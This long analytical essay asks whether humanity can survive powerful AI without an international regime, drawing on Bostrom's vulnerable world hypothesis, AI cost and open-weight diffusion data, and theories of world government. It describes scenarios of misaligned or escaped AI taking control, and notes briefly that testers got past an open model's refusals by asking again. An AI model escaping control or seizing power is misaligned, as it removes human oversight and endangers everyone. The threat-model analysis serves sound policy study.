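Fear can also lead countries to form a regime when they are already in trouble. Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems. Around four ended with an international agreement that had shut down most data centres because a rogue AI was already loose on the internet. This kind of regime appears in worlds that are already in danger, so simply comparing outcomes would make regimes look less useful than they are.

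The exercises provide some evidence that a regime can itself cause survival. In about ten of them, the organisers stipulated at the start that the United States and China had informally agreed to a deal, and these went much better on average. Because the organisers imposed the agreement, the better results can't be explained by unusually competent players having reached it. The evidence is weak, though, because whoever plays the AI systems often decides whether they are aligned. Kokotajlo also recalls about two failures in which players restricted compute for years but learned little about alignment. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over.

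### Planning only for the worlds one survives in

People who think survival is unlikely sometimes argue for planning as if the lucky case will happen. Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* borrows the idea from the card game Magic, where a losing player looks for the few draws that could still win and plays for them. Similarly, a commenter on AI 2040 argued that most effort should go into preparing for unlikely futures, such as one in which the political will to slow AI suddenly appears.

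Ladish was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who had proposed that people should maximise the "log odds" of survival, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of survival to the chance of catastrophe. Log odds rise whenever the chance of survival rises, so the better of two plans is the same by either measure. But going from 1% to 2% counts for about as much in log odds as going from 50% to 67%, which may encourage people who believe the true figure is near 1%.

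A planner can ignore any world where no available choice would change what happens. Worlds where humanity is lost whatever anyone does can be ignored because they add nothing to the value of any plan. Worlds that are safe whatever anyone does should be ignored too, but assuming survival keeps them in. Suppose that of 100 worlds, 50 are doomed, 40 are safe regardless, and 10 survive only if inspectors have working equipment on the day that governments finally agree. Someone who assumes survival is mostly picturing the 40 worlds where the equipment makes no difference, although the reason to build it is the other 10.

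A plan for the lucky case must also not do too much harm in the other cases. Ladish admits that "playing to your outs" may tempt people to assume "comfortable improbabilities", and "governments will agree, because otherwise we are dead anyway" could easily become such an assumption. *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* describes taking an umbrella on a hike when the chance of rain is 10% as a kind of bet on rain, which is only a slight inconvenience if the day is sunny. Research on verification is a similar bet, because it mostly uses money and researchers' time. A government that slowed its own AI programme because it assumed its rivals would soon sign a treaty would be risking far more.

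Even if most surviving worlds have a regime, efforts to improve survival may help most in worlds without one. In the middle row of the table, where 64% of surviving worlds have a regime, raising the chance of survival with a regime from 0.7 to 0.8 would add two percentage points to humanity's total chance. Raising the chance without one from 0.1 to 0.2 would add eight, because worlds without a regime are four times as common. The second improvement might be much harder to achieve.

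Greenblatt reasons similarly. International cooperation gives the best odds in his scheme, but he concludes that people should mainly work on Plans C and D, which together have 70% of the probability. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports a significant effort to slow AI down, but rejects the view that safety researchers should almost entirely give up technical work to campaign for it. It says that learning to make AI systems safe, especially those that will do alignment research themselves, is worth serious effort even for people who expect alignment to be difficult.

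## Whether the danger persists without a regime

Survivors of powerful AI would eventually have to build a regime only if the danger lasted until they did. The best-known argument that technology can create such lasting dangers is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been shades of grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys any civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

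Bostrom illustrates a black ball by changing one fact about physics. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and real bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and some glass. Szilard couldn't have kept this secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it too, and people would have wondered why a government was closing every physics department. After a few cities had been destroyed, there might be enough political will to confiscate batteries and glass. In Bostrom's optimistic version of this "easy nukes" scenario, people abandon the cities, give up electricity and live under constant surveillance. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb,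 and the danger returns as soon as someone relearns how to make glass.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development goes on, "a set of capabilities will at some point be attained" that makes "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". This condition, which is roughly the world as it is now, has three features:

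- Limited preventive policing. States can't watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99% of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
- Limited global governance. No reliable mechanism gets states to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

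Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen percent is more than double the share of humanity that died in the two world wars and the 1918 flu combined, but this threshold is still much lower than extinction or permanent loss of control. If an AI-designed plague killed a billion and a half people, Bostrom would call the world devastated, but humanity would still have survived in the sense Scher and Thiergart's claim uses. Their claim therefore needs the stronger hypothesis that the default outcome is an existential catastrophe, which Bostrom mentions but sets aside.

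He regards even the weaker hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also allows that vulnerabilities can close. Easy nukes would stop threatening civilisation if people could protect themselves from the explosions at a reasonable price, or if technology regressed so far that nobody could make the bombs. If neither happened, the world would be permanently vulnerable. So the danger from AI will persist only if a vulnerability opens and doesn't close by itself.

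### Which kind of vulnerability AI might be

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, which differ in who does the damage and why:

- Type-1 ("easy nukes"): destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is likely to bring it about. How easy it has to be depends on the harm. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, civilisation might cope. If the same five could make a pathogen that kills billions, it probably wouldn't.
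- Type-2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so. The Cold War would have been like this if whichever side struck first could have destroyed all the other's missiles and submarines.
- Type-2b ("worse global warming"): a great many actors each profit from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation. Climate change would qualify if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide.
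- Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology carries a hidden risk, so that even well-coordinated people decide to use it and cause a disaster by accident. The name comes from a hypothetical physics experiment that turns the planet into strange matter.

In a footnote, Bostrom treats a race to build superintelligence as a possible Type-2a vulnerability. A leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and giving up the lead to someone willing to take bigger risks. AI could plausibly fit the other types too. A model that could guide a small group through making a pandemic pathogen would create a Type-1 vulnerability. It would be Type-2b if every company found it profitable to hand a few more decisions to AI, until people no longer controlled anything important. It would be Type-0 if all developers trusted the same alignment test and the test was wrong.

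Some of these dangers would last longer than others. A race to superintelligence could end within a few years, either in catastrophe or with a winner whose safe system is far ahead of the rest. A hidden flaw in an alignment test will either cause a disaster or be discovered. But a Type-1 danger lasts as long as the means are available and somebody wants to use them, and a Type-2b danger lasts as long as those causing the damage benefit from it. The argument that AI will still be dangerous in fifty or a hundred years therefore depends mostly on the spread of dangerous abilities, and much less on the race that worries people today.

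### Knowledge, cost and access

Abilities seem to spread, and it is hard to see how anyone could reverse this. A trained model is a file, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive. A government that deleted a dangerous model probably could not prove to its rivals that no copy remained. Even if it could, engineers would still know how to train another. Barnett classes both algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to undo.

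Meanwhile, the computing power needed for any given level of ability keeps falling. For training, Scher and Thiergart cite a threefold yearly fall, which is the bottom of Barnett's range of threefold to 60-fold. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 100 chips in a little over six years at the slow rate, but in under two years at the fast one. Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training it, and a few chips may be enough to run a model that took tens of thousands to train.

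The price of using AI has fallen quickly too. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 this price has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, say this is four times faster than the fall in the price of DNA sequencing and 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, recounts that the cost of answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy fell from about $0.30 a question in January 2025 to $0.0004 in less than 18 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall, of 5- to 10-fold a year, but even at that rate something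 that costs $1 million now would cost between $10 and $320 in five years.

More people also gain access to strong models because some developers publish the weights. Britain's AI Security Institute compared how well open and closed models can carry out cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as the best closed models from February 2026, and about as well on long simulated attacks as a model from November 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several other estimates of how far open models trail closed ones.

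| What was compared | Lag behind the best closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ability, October 2025 | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Overall ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber ability, models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Cyber ability, two models from 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber ability, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
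| Models that run on a consumer graphics chip, August 2025 | a year or less | Epoch AI |

The lag isn't obviously shrinking, and even a few months can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyberattacks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. But even a lag that never shrinks only delays the spread of each ability. If a closed model crosses a dangerous threshold this year and these lags hold, anyone who wants an equivalent will probably be able to download one next year.

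All of these figures measure ability on tests, and they don't show that any ability now spreading could cause a catastrophe. AISI also warns against generalizing from cyber skills to other skills. There is therefore very good evidence that AI abilities become cheap and widespread, but much weaker evidence that a black ball is among them.

### Hanson's missing trend

In the 2018 blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable. He had yet to see a data series showing that guns, germs or hacking allow ever smaller groups to do ever more damage, as people in the technology industry often warn. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed that one person acting alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had compared weapons using an index of lethality.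 An AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

This is a fair challenge to anyone who says the danger is already growing, but it is weaker against Bostrom, whose hypothesis doesn't predict a smooth trend. A graph of explosive power up to 1940 would not have shown that anything like the Hiroshima bomb was coming. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, called the atomic bomb "the biggest fool thing we have ever done" and predicted it would never go off.

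Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each protected by a thin layer of oxide. Fire is unknown there because carbon dioxide puts fires out. But someone who made a little oxygen and an intense spark could ignite the sand, which burns hot enough to break down the carbon dioxide and release more oxygen. The inhabitants could live safely for ages and see no alarming trend before they learned enough chemistry to burn everything.

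Nielsen thinks that if an accident could easily destroy us and nature had had many chances to produce it, it would have happened already, but that this reasoning doesn't apply to designs. There are so many ways to arrange molecules that almost none have arisen by chance in billions of years, whereas someone who understands the subject can search in the right place. AI might make such searches much faster. It could then be dangerous even if AI systems stayed under control, because it could help people find black balls in biology or chemistry.

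Sandberg's point about support teams may not hold for AI either, because AI systems can do some of a team's work. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites an upper-bound estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. A lone attacker with a thousand agents would have some of the support a team provides. But the agents can't enrich uranium or grow a virus without equipment, so Kelly and Sandberg could still be right about attacks that depend on physical work. Hanson's request for data is also still reasonable. There is now a long data series on the price of AI abilities, but answering him would require one on actual harm.

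Hanson also worries about the remedy. "Bad cases make bad law", he writes, meaning that rules designed around unlikely extremes tend to be poor. Some extreme scenarios count against governance, and he doesn't see how to weigh them against those that favour it. Bostrom concedes that his paper covers almost none of the downsides. He sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" for stopping Type-1 attacks, in which everyone would wear a device around the neck that sends video and sound for AI to check. It would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP, and could keep a despot in power indefinitely. Inspecting data centres is far milder, but a regime might come to resemble the Panopticon if dangerous AI could run on any laptop.

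All of this leaves the danger from AI in place, but it means that some worlds might escape the danger only by setting up a tyranny nobody could remove. Those worlds would not count as survivors.

### Is the hypothesis too vague to be true or false?

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to the hypothesis's opening condition, that technological development continues. He calls it intrinsically ambiguous, since development could continue in many ways. Bostrom treats invention as a mostly random draw, which amounts to assuming that invention is semi-anarchic. Ćirković writes that this "seems to beg the question", by which he means it raises the question of why anyone should wait for a dangerous technology to appear and then police its use, when they could direct research away from it.

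He proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, that would show where the black balls are so that people could leave them in the urn. He points out that mechanics repair engines every day using a rough mental map of the parts, though a car owner who knows nothing about engines might think the job hopeless. To critics who think the map would be too complex to draw, he replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible, as Auguste Comte was when he felt sure that nobody would ever learn what stars are made of.

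Bostrom already goes some way towards this. He suggests adding textures to the balls that give a clue to their colour, and he recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For AI, though, a map would be unusually hard to draw. Engineers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, and Barnett thinks it may be impossible to know in advance when governments will pass the point of no return. Even with a map, leaving a ball in the urn only works if everybody leaves it there, so marking a line of AI research as a black ball would be an argument for an international regime to ban it.

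Ćirković's other proposal is to shrink the apocalyptic residual. He argues that totalitarian states and movements radicalise many of their members, like Ye Wenjie in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites an alien invasion after suffering in the Cultural Revolution. Fewer such states and movements would mean fewer people who want to destroy everything. Bostrom expects little from measures of this kind, because we have no idea whether it would take one such person or a million to devastate civilisation. If the number is equally likely to fall within any of the six powers of ten in that range, halving the residual reduces the risk by only about 5%, since a factor of two spans about 0.3 of a power of ten.

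Even eliminating the residual of people who want to cause destruction might not be enough to remove the danger from AI. A developer could lose control of a powerful system through misplaced confidence, without wishing to destroy anything. The system's own goals might also not be human, and Nielsen remarks that Bostrom's "diverse motivations" doesn't have a very clear meaning for beings very different from us.

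Careless uses of the hypothesis face a more serious charge of circularity. By definition, a black ball destroys civilisation unless civilisation changes how it governs itself. Anyone who calls AI a black ball has therefore already assumed that ordinary defences will fail, and can't use the label to prove it. Nielsen's "Friendly World Hypothesis" gives the other side a definite claim to defend. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to reach abilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable, even if it stays semi-anarchic. Nielsen sees a continuum of positions between the two hypotheses, and notes that what counts as a recipe for ruin depends partly on facts that people can change. Whether a virus starts a pandemic, for example, depends on the immunity of the people exposed to it. People could therefore make the world friendlier without controlling the technology.

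### Resilience and the defenders' head start

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, defend a view close to this in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. However quickly AI methods improve, people still have to build products with them, and organisations have to learn to use those products. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around them.

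Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can stop misuse by making the model itself safe. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, so most of the protection has to come from elsewhere, such as spam filters. They therefore recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and recover from them. They oppose strict non-proliferation because it concentrates AI in a few hands, which creates single points of failure, and because it becomes harder to enforce as costs fall. If they are right, dangerous uses of AI will persist without requiring a world regime, as computer viruses have.

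The weak point in this argument is that organizations can be slow to use AI well even when they can get it quickly. Regulations and old habits hold back a hospital far more than a criminal gang. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a dispute over this. Clem Delangue heads the model-sharing company Hugging Face, which had used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. He argued that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models, answered that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. AI companies are also quick to adopt their own products. Anthropic, whose pace of AI progress doubled, has no old factory to rebuild.

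Another limit of resilience is that it only helps when a disaster leaves people able to recover. It works well against blackouts, fraud and most cyberattacks, and it could stop a bad epidemic from becoming a devastating one, but humanity could not recover from extinction or from an AI system permanently taking control.

Defenders usually get the best models first, which is a large advantage. AISI describes the months before open models catch up as a window in which organisations can fix their weaknesses. Tabarrok adds that the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because frontier companies also keep making any given level of ability cheaper. But the open models that AISI tested were much cheaper than the older closed models they matched. On tasks that both solved every time, DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A developer that publishes an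 open model also can no longer monitor its users or withdraw it. AISI got past V4-Pro's few refusals by asking again.

Software developers may have little time to protect users, even after fixing a security flaw. When the makers of the Firefox browser fix a flaw, the fix becomes public before users receive the update, which leaves them exposed in the meantime. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This problem looks solvable, because companies could ship updates faster, and a browser with no flaws left would be permanently safe from this kind of attack.

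Other dangers are harder to fix. A vaccine has to reach billions of people, while an attacker needs to release a pathogen only once. Nielsen adds that markets undersupply protection, because whoever pays for it can't charge everyone who benefits. He suggests new financial instruments, or perhaps a tax on dangerous AI. National governments could pay for much of this protection without an international agreement, so defence might still win without a regime, but only if somebody decided to fund it.

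The head start also helps only against people who are behind. In a race to superintelligence, the most dangerous developer may be the one in front, and nobody has a better system to defend against it. Bostrom admits that differential technological development can't by itself solve problems where destruction keeps its advantage "even at technological maturity", when nearly everything that can be invented has been.

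### High now and low later

In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing the risk of extinction has astronomical value. He points out that if the risk is high and stays high, humanity will probably die out soon anyway, so surviving this century gains relatively little. In his simplest model, halving this century's risk is worth only as much as half a century of human life. The value is astronomical only if the risk soon falls to almost nothing, as some expect because they think humanity is in a "time of perils" and will be much safer once it gets through. Thorstad finds the reasons for expecting this weak.

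One of these reasons is that richer societies spend more on safety, much as they spend more on clean air. Thorstad replies that this argument applies better to dangers from consumption, such as climate change, than to dangers from new technology, such as AI and engineered pathogens. Another is that people will spread to other planets, but distance may not protect them much from a hostile superintelligence. A third is that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad sees no reason to expect wisdom to come so soon or to reduce the danger so much.

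Thorstad is sceptical that existential risk is high. But someone who believes that AI risk is high, and accepts his reasons for doubting that it will fall by itself, should conclude that a world without a regime won't last. His criticism therefore supports the conditional claim. It also means that those who make the claim must explain how a regime would bring the risk close to zero and keep it there for centuries, since halving the risk would only postpone the catastrophe.

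Thorstad's reasons are weaker against the defences specific to AI. A proof that a program has no memory errors, or a reliable alignment method that costs nothing extra to use, would lower the risk permanently without anyone becoming wiser.

### What has to be true of offence, defence and diffusion

A rough formula combines these arguments. Suppose that N groups can attempt something catastrophic with AI, knowingly or not, that each does so in a given year with probability p, and that defences fail to stop an attempt with probability q. The yearly risk is then about N × p × q, as long as the result is small. With 100 groups, a 0.1% yearly chance that each makes an attempt, and defences that fail one time in ten, the risk is about 1% a year.

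The number of groups, N, grows as access spreads. If the risk starts at 1% a year, N doubles annually and defences don't improve, the risk passes 10% a year within four years. If the defences' failure rate halves each year, the risk stays at 1%. If their failure rate falls by two-thirds each year, the risk shrinks by a third annually, and about 97% of such worlds survive for good without a regime. Imperfect defences can therefore be enough, but only if they keep improving faster than access spreads.

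The danger persists only if three conditions hold. First, some use of AI must be able to cause an irreversible catastrophe, which is a good deal worse than the loss of 15% of humanity. Second, diffusion must keep this ability within reach of people who would use it or lose control of it, despite obstacles such as the need for laboratory equipment. Third, defence must be unable to push q below some level above zero, however much people spend. Under these conditions, the risk eventually destroys any world that does nothing else about it.

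This is more likely for some dangers than for others. Attacks on software probably have no floor, because a program can in principle be free of flaws, and few such attacks would be irreversible. Engineered pathogens may have one, since human bodies can't be made resistant overnight, but air filters, masks and fast vaccines could push it very low, and it is unclear whether any pathogen could kill everyone. The case for a floor is strongest for runaway AI, if alignment remains so difficult or expensive that some developers skip it and the escaped system can overcome the defences against it. Each new generation of models could also bring dangers for which defences must be built from scratch. But if alignment becomes cheap, and aligned systems stay well ahead of the rest, the danger from runaway AI might fade as well.

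## Earlier arguments that world government is inevitable

Within months of the bombing of Hiroshima, many people had concluded that nuclear weapons would eventually destroy civilisation unless a world government was formed. Later writers have predicted a world government for reasons that depend less on any one weapon. No world government exists yet, but most of these predictions had no deadline.

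### One world or none

Albert Einstein wrote in an article quoted by *Time* in 1945 that "as long as there are sovereign nations possessing great power, war is inevitable." He thought the atomic bomb had made this problem more urgent but had not created it. According to Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*, he joined other prominent Americans that October in calling for a "Federal Constitution of the World". The new Federation of American Scientists took the message to the public in a cheap paperback, *One World or None*.

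The argument was that heavily armed sovereign states would sooner or later fight, and that once they had atomic bombs, they would eventually use them and ruin civilisation. Only an authority above the states could stop them from fighting, so the world had to either create one or be ruined.

Einstein wanted the United States to give the secret of the atomic bomb to a world government, with the Soviet Union among its founders. In *The Atomic Issue*, the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr (1945) pointed out that there was not much secret to give. Physicists had known the underlying science for decades, so nobody could lock it away or entrust it to an international commission. A world government would have had to control what states did, which is much harder than keeping a secret.

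By 1947 Einstein believed that a world government was "certain to come in time", as he wrote in a passage that The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008) reprints. He thought the only question was what people would have to sacrifice for it, and that even if there were another world war, the victor would set it up by force. He admitted that founding it would be very difficult and might lead to civil war if a member tried to leave.

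In 1950 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, by the end of the century humanity would be extinct, would have fallen back into barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or would be living under a single government that held all the major weapons of war. UnHerd (2021) noted that none of the three had happened.

Russell recognized that the third outcome was unlikely at the time. According to a Time magazine review of one of his books, he thought world government was impossible unless communism was overthrown or conquered the world. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, but no world government followed.

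In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (2024), the political scientist Daniel Deudney finds that ideas like these dominated the debate from about 1945 to 1960. Many people expected a nuclear war unless the world was reorganised very soon. Deudney points out that they believed this before anyone had built large arsenals or hydrogen bombs. When the weapons became far more destructive, most strategists turned to deterrence instead, arguing that no state would start a nuclear war if it expected to be destroyed in return.

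### From a world state to mutual restraint

Deudney has also made a more careful version of the argument, which holds that the right size for a political unit depends on how much damage people can do to each other. A state protects its citizens by keeping violence outside its borders, but it can't keep out missiles that can cross any border within an hour. Theorists used to compare states to billiard balls, which collide without breaking, but Deudney says nuclear weapons have made them as fragile as eggs.

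Deudney (2016) concludes in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* that we should expect either a catastrophic war or an exit from anarchy. "Anarchy" here means the lack of any authority above states. This conclusion is very similar in form to Scher and Thiergart's claim, because it implies that a world that avoids catastrophe will have changed how states govern themselves.

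Deudney thinks nuclear weapons make a world authority necessary, but he also sees a serious obstacle to creating one. In the past, large states usually formed because one group conquered its neighbours or because several groups united against an outside enemy. Nuclear weapons make it easier to destroy a rival but much harder to conquer one, and humanity as a whole has no outside enemy.

The realist Hans Morgenthau also thought a world state was necessary, but he believed it was impossible until people felt as loyal to the world as they did to their nations. This shows why needing something is a poor reason to expect it. James Burnham proposed that the United States use its early monopoly on the bomb to destroy the Soviet Union and then form a world government.

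Deudney avoids the obstacle by rejecting a world state, which he also fears could become a despotism. He proposes a union of states that restrain each other, in which no state keeps nuclear weapons ready for use. Members could keep the means to rebuild them, stored at heavily protected sites under mutual monitoring. A state that decided to use a nuclear weapon would then need much longer to have one ready. The union would have no world army, and members could leave.

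Deudney's union is an international regime by Krasner's definition, so the most developed version of "one world or none" is no longer a prediction of world government. Deudney doesn't say the union is inevitable or give a date for it. He used to hope the use of a nuclear weapon would shock governments into reform, but now thinks it might lead to more arms racing and further use.

### Wendt's five stages

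*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) describes Alexander Wendt as perhaps America's most influential theorist of international relations. In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), Wendt predicts a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He guesses that it will take 100 to 200 years, though he adds a question mark and says that his theory does not depend on the number.

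Wendt's world state could be quite loose. Countries could keep their own armies, cultures, economies and local politics, and the world state might have no single leader. But countries would have to obey its decisions about the use of force. Wendt says a completed European Union would be a world state if it covered the globe.

He starts from Deudney's argument about weapons and adds a reason why they keep getting more destructive. Under anarchy, states that can't trust each other look for a technological lead, and their rivals have to copy it or risk defeat. The resulting weapons make war between equally matched states ever more damaging.

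Wendt doesn't think this is enough. Drawing on the philosopher Gregory Kavka, he notes that a state that launches a nuclear attack can expect to be destroyed itself. States may therefore prefer a standoff to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. Thomas Hobbes argued that people should obey a ruler to escape the violence of life without one. That may be a good reason to obey an existing ruler, but people who don't trust each other may never manage to create one.

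Wendt adds the desire for recognition, an idea he takes from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. Recognising people means accepting that they count, so that others may not kill or use them at will. People want this for themselves and for their groups, and sometimes die for it. Wendt argues that unequal recognition doesn't last, because those who lack it resist and are hard to suppress. The dominant side also gains little from it, since a master who regards a slave as worthless can't value the slave's respect.

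Together, recognition and the rising cost of war push the world through five stages, each of which solves a problem in the one before:

1. System of states. States have no rights against each other, and any of them may be conquered. Conquered peoples try to break away, while equal rivals wear each other out until they agree to recognise each other.
2. Society of states. States accept each other's sovereignty but still fight limited wars. As these wars become more expensive, citizens become less willing to die in them.
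3. World society. States settle their disputes peacefully, but nobody has to help the victim if one of them turns aggressive.
4. Collective security. Each state defends all the others. But any of them can still leave, rearm and decide on its own to kill foreigners.
5. World state. States give up the right to make that decision on their own, and recognition becomes something that a court or a police force can enforce.

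The world may skip stages or fall back. Wendt thinks that if the Axis powers had conquered the world in the Second World War, the conquered peoples would either have broken free, restarting the process, or have won equal recognition, producing a stable world state.

The last step is the least convincing. Immanuel Kant expected history to end in a peaceful federation of republics that kept their sovereignty, which is roughly stage 4. Wendt objects that recognition isn't secure if it depends on the goodwill of the powerful. He also expects small states and groups to become more dangerous to the great powers as weapons spread. That gives the great powers a reason to make concessions, but they could respond with better defences or a few treaties instead. An international regime on AI wouldn't need stage 5, because sovereign states could run one at stage 4 or earlier.

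### Puppies, agency and death

Wendt's explanation is teleological, meaning that it refers to the end a process tends towards. A full explanation of a puppy's growth has to mention the adult dog, even though the puppy isn't trying to become one. Wendt denies that this involves the future causing the past. In his account, the world keeps changing because each stage is unstable, until it reaches a stable one, much as a marble rolls around a bowl until it settles at the bottom. People choose the route and the speed, but he thinks every route leads to a world state.

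In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, Vaughn Shannon (2005) objects that very little in human affairs is as certain as death. Constructivism, the school Wendt helped found, holds that states and people create the rules of world politics together and can change them. Shannon accuses Wendt of relying on human agency while leaving no room for it. If people can change the rules, history can go backwards as well as forwards, and a world state is possible but not inevitable.

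Wendt replied to Shannon in the same journal. He wrote that thinking about the end-state makes people aware of how their everyday actions help or hinder it, gives them hope, and supports the belief that groups, like individuals, can decide their own fate.

This answers the charge that his theory makes people passive, since a student who is sure to graduate still has to do the work. But it doesn't answer Shannon's stronger point that if humanity can decide its own fate, it could presumably decide to stay at stage 4. Wendt needs to show that it would never keep making that choice. A related objection, published in E-International Relations, is that chance events can lock institutions into one path. Feedback that rewards states for cooperating might make a loose federation permanent as easily as it leads to a world state.

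Wendt has since made his prediction depend more on what people come to believe. Wendt (2015), in *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, still calls a world state inevitable but says that a moral argument is now essential to the explanation. He still expects it to take 100 or 200 years, as he did twelve years earlier. Democracies believe that power should answer to those it affects, yet they claim the right to kill foreigners who have no say. He expects this contradiction to push a world of democracies into a world state. He assumes that democracy will spread everywhere, and he may be wrong about the effect of the contradiction, since people can live with contradictions for a very long time.

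Wendt's puppy analogy also has a condition that the title of his article omits. He writes that an organism will inevitably become an adult "unless interrupted by disease or death", and a nuclear war that killed everyone would interrupt the growth of a world state. His theory therefore implies that a world state is inevitable if humanity survives long enough. The weapons that drive the process also make extinction more likely, but Wendt doesn't estimate how likely. He discusses nuclear war mainly as an event whose painful memories might encourage the survivors to unite.

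### The singleton and the long trend

Bostrom's short note *What is a Singleton?* (2005, published in a journal in 2006) makes a broader and more modest prediction, that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He judged this singleton hypothesis "more likely true than not". A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory, such as taxation. It might be a world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everybody follows because its followers favour each other.

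His first reason is that political organisation has grown in scale over history. People once lived in bands of hunter-gatherers, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and have now added regional alliances and global organisations. He also thinks that a state or group with a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology could stop everyone else from catching up. Support for a singleton might also grow gradually as people came to see that they needed one to prevent arms races, perhaps after a terrible war.

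Technology could also make a singleton last. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection and mind control might let it stop every internal challenge, perhaps forever. Bostrom notes that cryptography could instead make central control harder.

Wendt relies on the historical trend too. He cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. Extrapolating this decline doesn't support his timetable. At that average rate, the number halves about every 260 years, so it would take roughly another 2,000 years to get from 200 to one.

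The number of states has also risen since 1945, as colonies became independent. Wendt counts this in favour of his theory, because peoples have to win recognition before they can join a larger union as equals. He may be right, but if both mergers and break-ups can count as progress, the theory is hard to test by counting states.

More fundamentally, the causes of the trend may not continue. If states grew mainly through conquest and fear of outsiders, as Deudney says, we have little reason to expect the trend to continue until there is a single world state. Another weakness is that most of the recent additions to Bostrom's list, such as international organisations, exist alongside nation states without replacing them, so the highest level of organisation is no longer the most powerful.

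### Why competition might keep states apart

Waltz's theory of international politics, as Wendt describes it, predicts that anarchy will sustain itself rather than give way to world government. States that fail to balance against their rivals eventually disappear, leaving a world of states that balance, whether or not anyone intends this. The same process would favour states with productive economies, effective armies and quick adoption of new weapons. A state that handed its forces to a world authority while its rivals kept theirs would take a huge risk, and a state that tried to rule everyone would face an alliance of the rest.

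Wendt agrees that competition drives states to copy each other's weapons, but he thinks the growing destructiveness of war will eventually make them stop competing. Waltz can answer that the danger only makes them careful. The Cold War fits Waltz's view better, since two states with enough weapons to destroy each other chose to remain separate.

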